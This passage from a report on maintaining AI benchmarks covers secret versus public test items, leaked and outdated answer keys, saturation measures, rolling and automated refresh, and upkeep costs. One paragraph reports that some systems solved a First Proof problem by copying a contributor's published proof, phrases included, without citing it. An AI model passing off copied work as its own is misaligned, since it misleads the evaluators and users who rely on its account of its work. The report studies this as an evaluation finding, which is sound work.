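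The fixed date makes leaks during the test almost harmless. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with zero data retention, so the organisers left that model out of the April trials. Its servers received the problems only during the test, less than two weeks before they became public.

Money from AI companies also has less influence here than it had on FrontierMath. Anthropic and OpenAI have given First Proof unrestricted donations, which help pay for the problems and the marking but not the editorial board. The organisers disclosed the donations alongside the results. Gilbert, in *First Proof, Second Proof*, recalls that contributors compared the risk to that of drug companies sponsoring medical trials, and debated whether they should be paid for such valuable data.

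A one-use test has to be small, because each problem needs an unpublished proof and several specialists to mark the attempts. With ten problems, a score of six has a 95% Wilson interval of about 31% to 83%. First Proof (2026) reports that the best system solved nine of ten in October, an interval of 60% to 98%. The two rounds used different problems, so some of the rise could be due to an easier set. The April trials also screened out problems that ordinary models could solve with a standard method, so a score of six probably understates how many research problems of this size the best system could solve.

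The organisers' demand for openness also limited the test to systems built on publicly available models, which excluded Google's Aletheia and the unreleased version of Claude Mythos. First Proof therefore tests systems that mathematicians can use, and may miss the best ones that AI companies have.

### What secrecy hides

Keeping test items private can make a specialist's work useful for years instead of weeks, but it prevents outsiders from checking the items for errors. Humanity's Last Exam was public, so FutureHouse could check its chemistry and biology answers about six months after release, and the organisers then ran their own audits. With FrontierMath, outsiders had to wait for Epoch to discover that 42% of the problems needed correction or removal.

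However, making test items public does not guarantee that problems with them will be found quickly. OpenAI published its audit of SWE-bench Verified 18 months after releasing the benchmark, and Epoch AI announced the problems with FrontierMath 18 months after introducing it. Each organisation checked its own benchmark. Someone has to pay for an audit whether or not the items are public, but publishing them lets critics do one without the owner's consent.

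Scores on private test items are also hard to reproduce. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* notes that OpenAI reported over 32% for o3-mini when the model could use a Python tool, while Epoch measured 11% with its own set-up. Both figures may be accurate, since a model's tools and time limits affect its score, but outsiders could not run the test to find out what caused the difference.

Readers of a private test's results also cannot easily judge what the problems measure. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem by finding a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work. Epoch disclosed this, but readers cannot look for other shortcuts themselves. Readers of First Proof's results can check for such shortcuts. Three systems solved one of the June problems by adapting the contributor's earlier published proof, and some copied its phrases and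 labels without citing it. Anyone can compare the texts and decide how much originality to credit.

### Compromises

Organisers can publish everything except the live items. *M-GATE* (2026), a language test, releases its method, its results and some example items. It argues that another team could build a comparable set, and that readers can trust the scores because the automatic graders agree with professional annotators. But good graders do not make up for faulty items, and readers may not see those faults if organisers choose their best items as examples.

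A random sample would be more informative. Twelve problems drawn at random from the original FrontierMath would have included about five that needed correction or removal, enough to alarm any specialist who worked through them. A small sample is less likely to reveal a moderate error rate. If 5% of the items are faulty, a random sample of 12 has a 54% chance of containing no faulty items.

An outside auditor could check more items without publishing them. Under a confidentiality agreement, independent specialists could fully solve a sample of a private set, as students did for Humanity's Last Exam, and publish only the error rate. The owner should not choose the sample. A third party can also run the tests, but *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) warns that a confidential test still raises concerns about transparency and reproducibility. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*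 (2026) instead proposes publishing items in a form that models can answer but not learn from. That protection would have to hold even if somebody copied out the questions in plain text.

**Delayed release** gives critics access to test material once it no longer needs to be secret. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) provides the solutions, referees' reports, logs and source code from the October round. An evaluator with a larger set could retire and publish part of it at intervals, if it could afford replacements. Evaluators can also post an encrypted answer key before the test, as First Proof did in February, so that readers can confirm afterwards that nobody changed the answers.

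In mathematics, organisers can sometimes do without an answer key. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) tests models on 68 published problems that nobody had solved by August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step, so the organisers do not need to know the answer. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems (3%). Anyone can inspect the questions, and there is no solution to leak, but once someone publishes a solution, later models may have been trained on it.

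## Repairing and replacing items, and what it costs

Privacy protects an item from leaks, but its key can still be wrong or go out of date, and better models can still make it too easy. Each fault needs its own repair:

| Why the item stops being useful | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The key was wrong from the start | 42% of FrontierMath's problems had errors | Correct the item or drop it |
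| The facts or guidelines changed | Lung-cancer questions in MedGUIDE | Update the key |
| The item leaked | SWE-bench Verified | Replace it with a new item |
| All leading models solve it | Most of MMLU | Replace it with a harder item |

A dataset can have several of these faults. SWE-bench Verified had unfair tests and leaked solutions, and the Center for AI Safety replaced it on its public dashboard because leading models were approaching the maximum score.

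### Answers that go out of date

SelfAware, a question dataset from 2023, includes a question about which country has the most people, with China as the listed answer. India has since overtaken China, so a model that answers correctly is marked wrong. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) looked for outdated answers like this in five datasets published between 2017 and 2023. They used a language model to pick out the questions whose answers can change, and software to search the web for the answers as of July 2025. Depending on the dataset, 24% to 64% of the listed answers to these questions differed from those the search found.

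The upper figure is hard to believe because it comes from BoolQ, whose questions have yes-or-no answers, and random answers would contradict the key only about half the time. Also, about 10% of the answers retrieved by the search failed a manual check against the evidence. But the problem is probably real even in Natural Questions, the dataset with the fewest outdated keys, where seven of the eight models lost marks for giving the newer answer on 10% to 16% of the changeable questions. The eighth, GPT-4o-mini, did so on 24%, but it had also extracted the "current" answers from the search results, so the study was partly comparing the model with itself.

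Professional guidelines can change even faster. MedGUIDE, a 2025 test, covers cancer treatment under the US National Comprehensive Cancer Network's guidelines. In *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*, Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026) had experts compare two groups of MedGUIDE questions with the latest guidelines. The answer keys were still right for 92.2% of the questions on the main form of liver cancer, but only 43.8% of those on the main form of lung cancer. The lung guideline goes through four to six versions a year, and the liver guideline one to three.

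Training a model on current guidance can lower its score on an outdated test. Huang and colleagues trained several versions of a small model on current guidance. The best version's lung-cancer score rose from 44.8% to 58.4% on a test with current answer keys, but fell from 32.7% to 23.2% on MedGUIDE's lung-cancer questions, only 43.8% of which have current keys. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 85.1% on the same MedGUIDE questions, so it must have matched an outdated key on at least 41% of them. It may have learned the old guidance, or picked the nearest option when the current answer was not available. In either case, its score does not show a hospital that the model knows how to treat lung cancer today.

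### How fast tests saturate

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured saturation in 60 text benchmarks. They took the gap between the best and fifth-best models, divided it by the gap's standard error to get *R*, and calculated

*S* = e^(−*R*²)

*S* is 1 when the two models tie and close to 0 when the gap between them is much larger than the error. For 29 of the 60 benchmarks, *S* was at least 0.7, which Akhtar and colleagues class as high or very high saturation.

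That count depends heavily on an unusual way of calculating the standard error. To stop very large datasets from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues treated a test with *n* items as if it had only √*n*. For a 500-item test on which the best model scores 95% and the fifth 91%, their method gives a standard error of 7.6 points and an *S* of 0.76, so the test counts as highly saturated. The usual formula gives 1.6 points and an *S* of 0.002, so the test separates the models well. When they tried the usual formula, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band, out of five, though their order changed little (a rank correlation of 0.92). The study is therefore better evidence of which benchmarks are more saturated than of how many are saturated. The index also counts a test as saturated when the leading models all get the same low score.

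Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated by this measure, compared with 54.5% of those over five years old. The trend is not statistically significant, but the figures suggest that many tests lose much of their ability to separate leading models within two years. Private benchmarks were no less saturated than public ones, but the sample included only four of them, too few to show much about whether secrecy helps. Benchmarks assembled by experts seemed to last longer than others of similar age.

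Models passed human performance on SuperGLUE, a language test, within 18 months of its release, according to *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026). As noted earlier, the best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose by 57 points in eight months, partly through copied fixes. Organisers of a coding test should probably plan to replace their hardest tasks every year.

### Audits and retirement rules

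A scheduled audit catches both wrong keys and outdated ones. How often to run one depends on the subject. An annual audit may be enough for the liver-cancer questions, but the lung-cancer questions need one after every new version of the guideline, or about five times a year. Organisers can save work by recording which guideline paragraph each key relies on and checking only the items whose paragraph has changed.

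Akhtar and colleagues advise organisers to decide in advance when they will revise or retire a test. Esposito and Zhang give another reason to do so. A company with influence over a benchmark can improve its standing by removing items its models do badly on, without altering any scores. A fixed rule, such as retiring any item that all five leading models have solved twice, makes this harder.

### Rolling collection

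Rolling datasets add material that appeared after the tested models' training data ends. In programming, software can automate most of this. *SWE-rebench* (2025) describes a pipeline that keeps collecting new bug reports and fixes from GitHub. By June 2026 the leaderboard had 860 curated tasks (Andriushchenko, *SWE-rebench leaderboard*, 2026). A similar project, SWE-bench-Live, planned monthly updates and grew from 1,319 tasks in May 2025 to 1,565 in June. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) describes how its pipeline also sets up the software and validates the tests automatically. Some of the tests may still be unfair, as in the original SWE-bench.

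Small updates produce noisy scores. AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard* reports that the project has moved from small monthly updates to larger batches, with 110 new tasks for March, April and part of May 2026. If a model solves 60% of them, the standard error of its score is 4.7 points. With only one month's tasks, about 45, the standard error would be around 7 points, which is too large to separate most leading models.

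Updates can also stop. LiveCodeBench collects problems from programming contests, but as of 10 July 2026 its latest public release ended with problems from April 2025, according to systems-analysis.ru. Any model trained since then may have seen all 1,055 problems in the release.

Medical datasets can use work that experts have already done for other reasons. SciConBench takes its questions and answers from Cochrane reviews, in which specialists summarise the research on a treatment. Every month its software adds new reviews and replaces outdated ones with their latest editions, which keeps the answer keys current. *LiveMedBench* (2026) collects cases weekly from online medical communities and had 2,756 at publication. Of the models tested, 84% did significantly worse on cases from after their training data ended. This could be because older cases had leaked into the training data, or because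 the later cases were harder or depended on newer guidance.

The most detailed budget comes from Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LiveClin*. Their dataset has 6,605 questions based on 1,407 recently published case reports, and they plan to replace all of them every January and July. Models write the questions and physicians check them. Each update should take 11.3 days and cost $53,500:

| Stage | Cost |
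|---|---|
| Collecting case reports | $0 |
| Writing questions with models | $3,500 |
| Checking, mainly by physicians | $45,000 |
| Running the tested models | $5,000 |

Checking accounts for 84% of the cost because models have made writing the questions cheap. In a trial, physicians took 189 hours to write questions for 100 case reports, at a cost of $4,534, while the models cost $244. Other physicians accepted 92.5% of the physicians' questions and 89.5% of the models' questions. They accepted 98.4% of the models' questions that had passed a final automatic check.

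The budget assumes that a physician costs $24 an hour. At $100 an hour, the rate used for earlier estimates in this report, the checking would cost $187,500 and the whole update $196,000. Two updates a year would cost almost $400,000.

### Automated refresh

MMBench is a set of multiple-choice questions about images. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *MMBench-Live*, built a system that produces a new version of it without human help:

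1. A model describes each type of task in the original test and the kind of image it uses.
2. Software searches for recent images. A model looks at the first ten results and rewrites the search if fewer than seven are suitable.
3. Models write a question and an answer for each image, along with a plan for finding the answer with software tools.
4. The tools carry out the plan. They can locate objects, estimate distances and read text, and they report what they find in words.
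5. Another model, which cannot see the image, answers the question from these reports. The item stays in the test only if this answer matches the proposed key.

An update of 5,900 items takes one to two hours and costs about $30, or half a cent per item. People checked random samples and found 96% of the answers correct, so about 230 of the items probably have incorrect answers.

Six small open models ranked in a similar order on the old and new versions, with a rank correlation of 0.83, but six models are too few to establish that the versions are interchangeable. The ranking may also depend on which models help build the test. Qwen3-VL came third on the main version, which OpenAI and Google models had helped to build. It came first on a second version, for which Liu and colleagues replaced OpenAI's models with Qwen3-VL and a related model for planning the tasks and collecting the images.

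Images with checkable answers are an unusually easy case. The answer to a question about which of two cups is nearer the camera is in the picture and will not change. A tool can estimate the distances, and almost anyone can spot a wrong answer. Questions about how to advise the parent of a feverish child have none of these advantages, so someone qualified has to check each one. If a pharmacist spent just five minutes on each of 5,900 items at $100 an hour, the checking would raise the cost of a $30 update to about $49,000.

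Some mathematics problems fall in between. *EternalMath* (2026) turns newly published theorems into problems with very little human work. Each problem costs less than $10 in model fees, which is still far more than half a cent, and the method relies on a model to interpret the theorem correctly.

### Comparing scores across versions

When organisers replace items, they can make a test harder or easier without meaning to. Suppose model A scored 70% on last year's version and model B scores 72% on this year's. If model A scores only 64% on the new version, model B's lead is 8 points, not 2. **Re-running old models** is the most direct way to detect a change in difficulty, and Wang and colleagues plan to do it at every LiveClin update. Companies withdraw their models from service, after which they can't be re-run, so it helps to include some models whose weights the organisers can keep.

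Comparing models on **shared items** is cheaper because the organisers can reuse model A's saved responses. If 350 of 500 items stay the same, they can compare the two models on those 350. The comparison is less precise, and the shared items are the oldest, so newer models are more likely to have seen them in training.

SciConBench combines the two methods. Every month it tests the same three control models alongside the newest models from seven developers. All of them answer a fixed core set of questions and a set drawn from recent reviews. If the controls do worse on a new month's questions, those questions are probably harder. If a new model beats the controls by much more on the core set than on recent questions, the core set may have leaked.

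If organisers correct only the answer key, they can mark the saved responses again, but if they change the question, they have to rerun the models. Old versions should stay accessible so that readers can tell which scores are comparable. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* links to the unrepaired version for this purpose.

*LiveBench*, a general test with frequently updated questions, comes in numbered or dated releases. Epoch AI explains that each release has a fixed set of tasks and marking rules, so scores are comparable within a release. According to the documentation for the Inspect Evals version, users can select a release by date, but an update that adds a new type of task might break the code. Someone therefore has to maintain the code as well as the questions.

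Organisers can also compare models on a set that shrinks as problems are solved. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) proposes dropping any problem that someone solved before a model's training cutoff, then comparing all models on the rest. This removes the same known leaks for every model, but as more problems are solved, the remaining ones may be too few or too hard to separate the models.

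### A yearly budget

For a test with *N* items, the yearly cost of upkeep is roughly

*N* × (*r* × *c* + *k*) + the cost of running models

where *r* is the share of items replaced, *c* the cost of a new item and *k* the cost of checking an existing one. With 500 items, 30% replaced at $430 each and all of them checked at $50 each, this gives

500 × (0.30 × $430 + $50) = 500 × $179 = $89,500

before any model runs. The $430 is the estimate by Wan and colleagues for a GDPval task. The other two figures are only illustrative. At $100 an hour, $50 buys half an hour of a specialist's time. The share replaced could be anywhere from a few per cent in a stable subject to 100% twice a year for LiveClin.

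| Share replaced | Check costs $10 | Check costs $50 | Check costs $200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $26,500 | $46,500 | $121,500 |
| 30% | $69,500 | $89,500 | $164,500 |
| 60% | $134,000 | $154,000 | $229,000 |

The cost of checking matters most when few items need replacing. Half an hour may be enough to compare a dose with a guideline, but not to check a FrontierMath problem that takes a specialist several hours. Checking every item five times a year, as the lung-cancer guideline might require, would raise the total from $89,500 to $189,500. A language model could check the items first. If it flagged 39% of them, as OpenAI's filter did on SWE-Bench Pro, and specialists checked only those, a round would cost about $10,000 instead of $25,000, but the specialists would miss any fault the model had overlooked.

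New items may also cost more than $430. At the earlier estimate of $760, which includes writing time, the yearly total would be $139,000.

Esposito and Zhang argue that the cost rises as models improve, because fewer people can write items that leading models fail. They use pay data from micro1, which supplies professionals for AI training and evaluation. Workers there usually earn more per hour than in their main job, and this premium was 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest. If harder items raised *c* by 28%, to about $550, the yearly budget would grow by $18,000. The data show that harder tasks pay more, but not that the price rises over time.

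At $430 an item, the first version of this test would cost $215,000. Even on the basic budget, upkeep would exceed that in less than two and a half years.

Running the models and grading their answers can cost very little, or more than the rest of the budget combined. LiveClin sets aside $5,000 per update. On FrontierMath Erdős, Epoch AI allowed up to $300 per problem, and GPT-6 Astra's run on 68 problems cost roughly $20,000. At up to $300 per item, a 500-item dataset would cost up to $150,000 for each model. If specialists grade the work, as in GDPval, nine judgements at $86 each add up to $774 per item for each model. Grading three old models on the 150 new items would cost almost $350,000, about four times the rest of the budget.

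This matters less when people use the test more often. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to make evaluation cheaper, recommends spreading the costs of building and refreshing a test over the evaluations that use it. The $89,500 comes to $4,475 per evaluation if organisers test 20 models a year, and about $450 if they test 200.

### Who pays

Suppose 200 companies use this test to choose a model, and good upkeep saves each of them $1,000 a year by preventing bad choices. Together they gain $200,000, more than twice the $89,500 cost of upkeep, but no single company would pay that much to save $1,000. Each would prefer to let another company pay, because anyone can use a public test once it is repaired. Esposito and Zhang find the same problem in an economic model, where organisers receive only part of the benefit of an accurate test and so spend less on it than would be best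 for everyone. They derive this result from the model's assumptions and do not measure the size of the shortfall.

The update records are consistent with their argument. Jiang and colleagues note that nobody had systematically updated the five datasets they examined, although two gained more than 1,000 citations each in 2024. LiveCodeBench's public releases fell more than a year behind. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, calls the official SWE-bench leaderboard "infrequently updated", though its organisers had just run the current models. Lack of money is only one possible reason. Researchers can publish a paper about a new dataset but will probably get much less credit for its fourth update, so they may move on even if funding is available.

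Companies with an interest in AI pay for much of the work that gets done. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, staff at Ant Group helped build LiveClin, and the AI company Nebius runs SWE-rebench. Their money keeps tests going, but it can let them influence which items stay. Esposito and Zhang therefore recommend public or partly public funding and independent management, with the live items kept secret and the procedures published.

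An organisation that maintains a test for its own use has a much stronger incentive to repair it, because it gets the full benefit of every repair. By the same formula, a hospital with 100 private items on its own dosing guideline would pay about $17,900 a year, excluding the cost of model runs.
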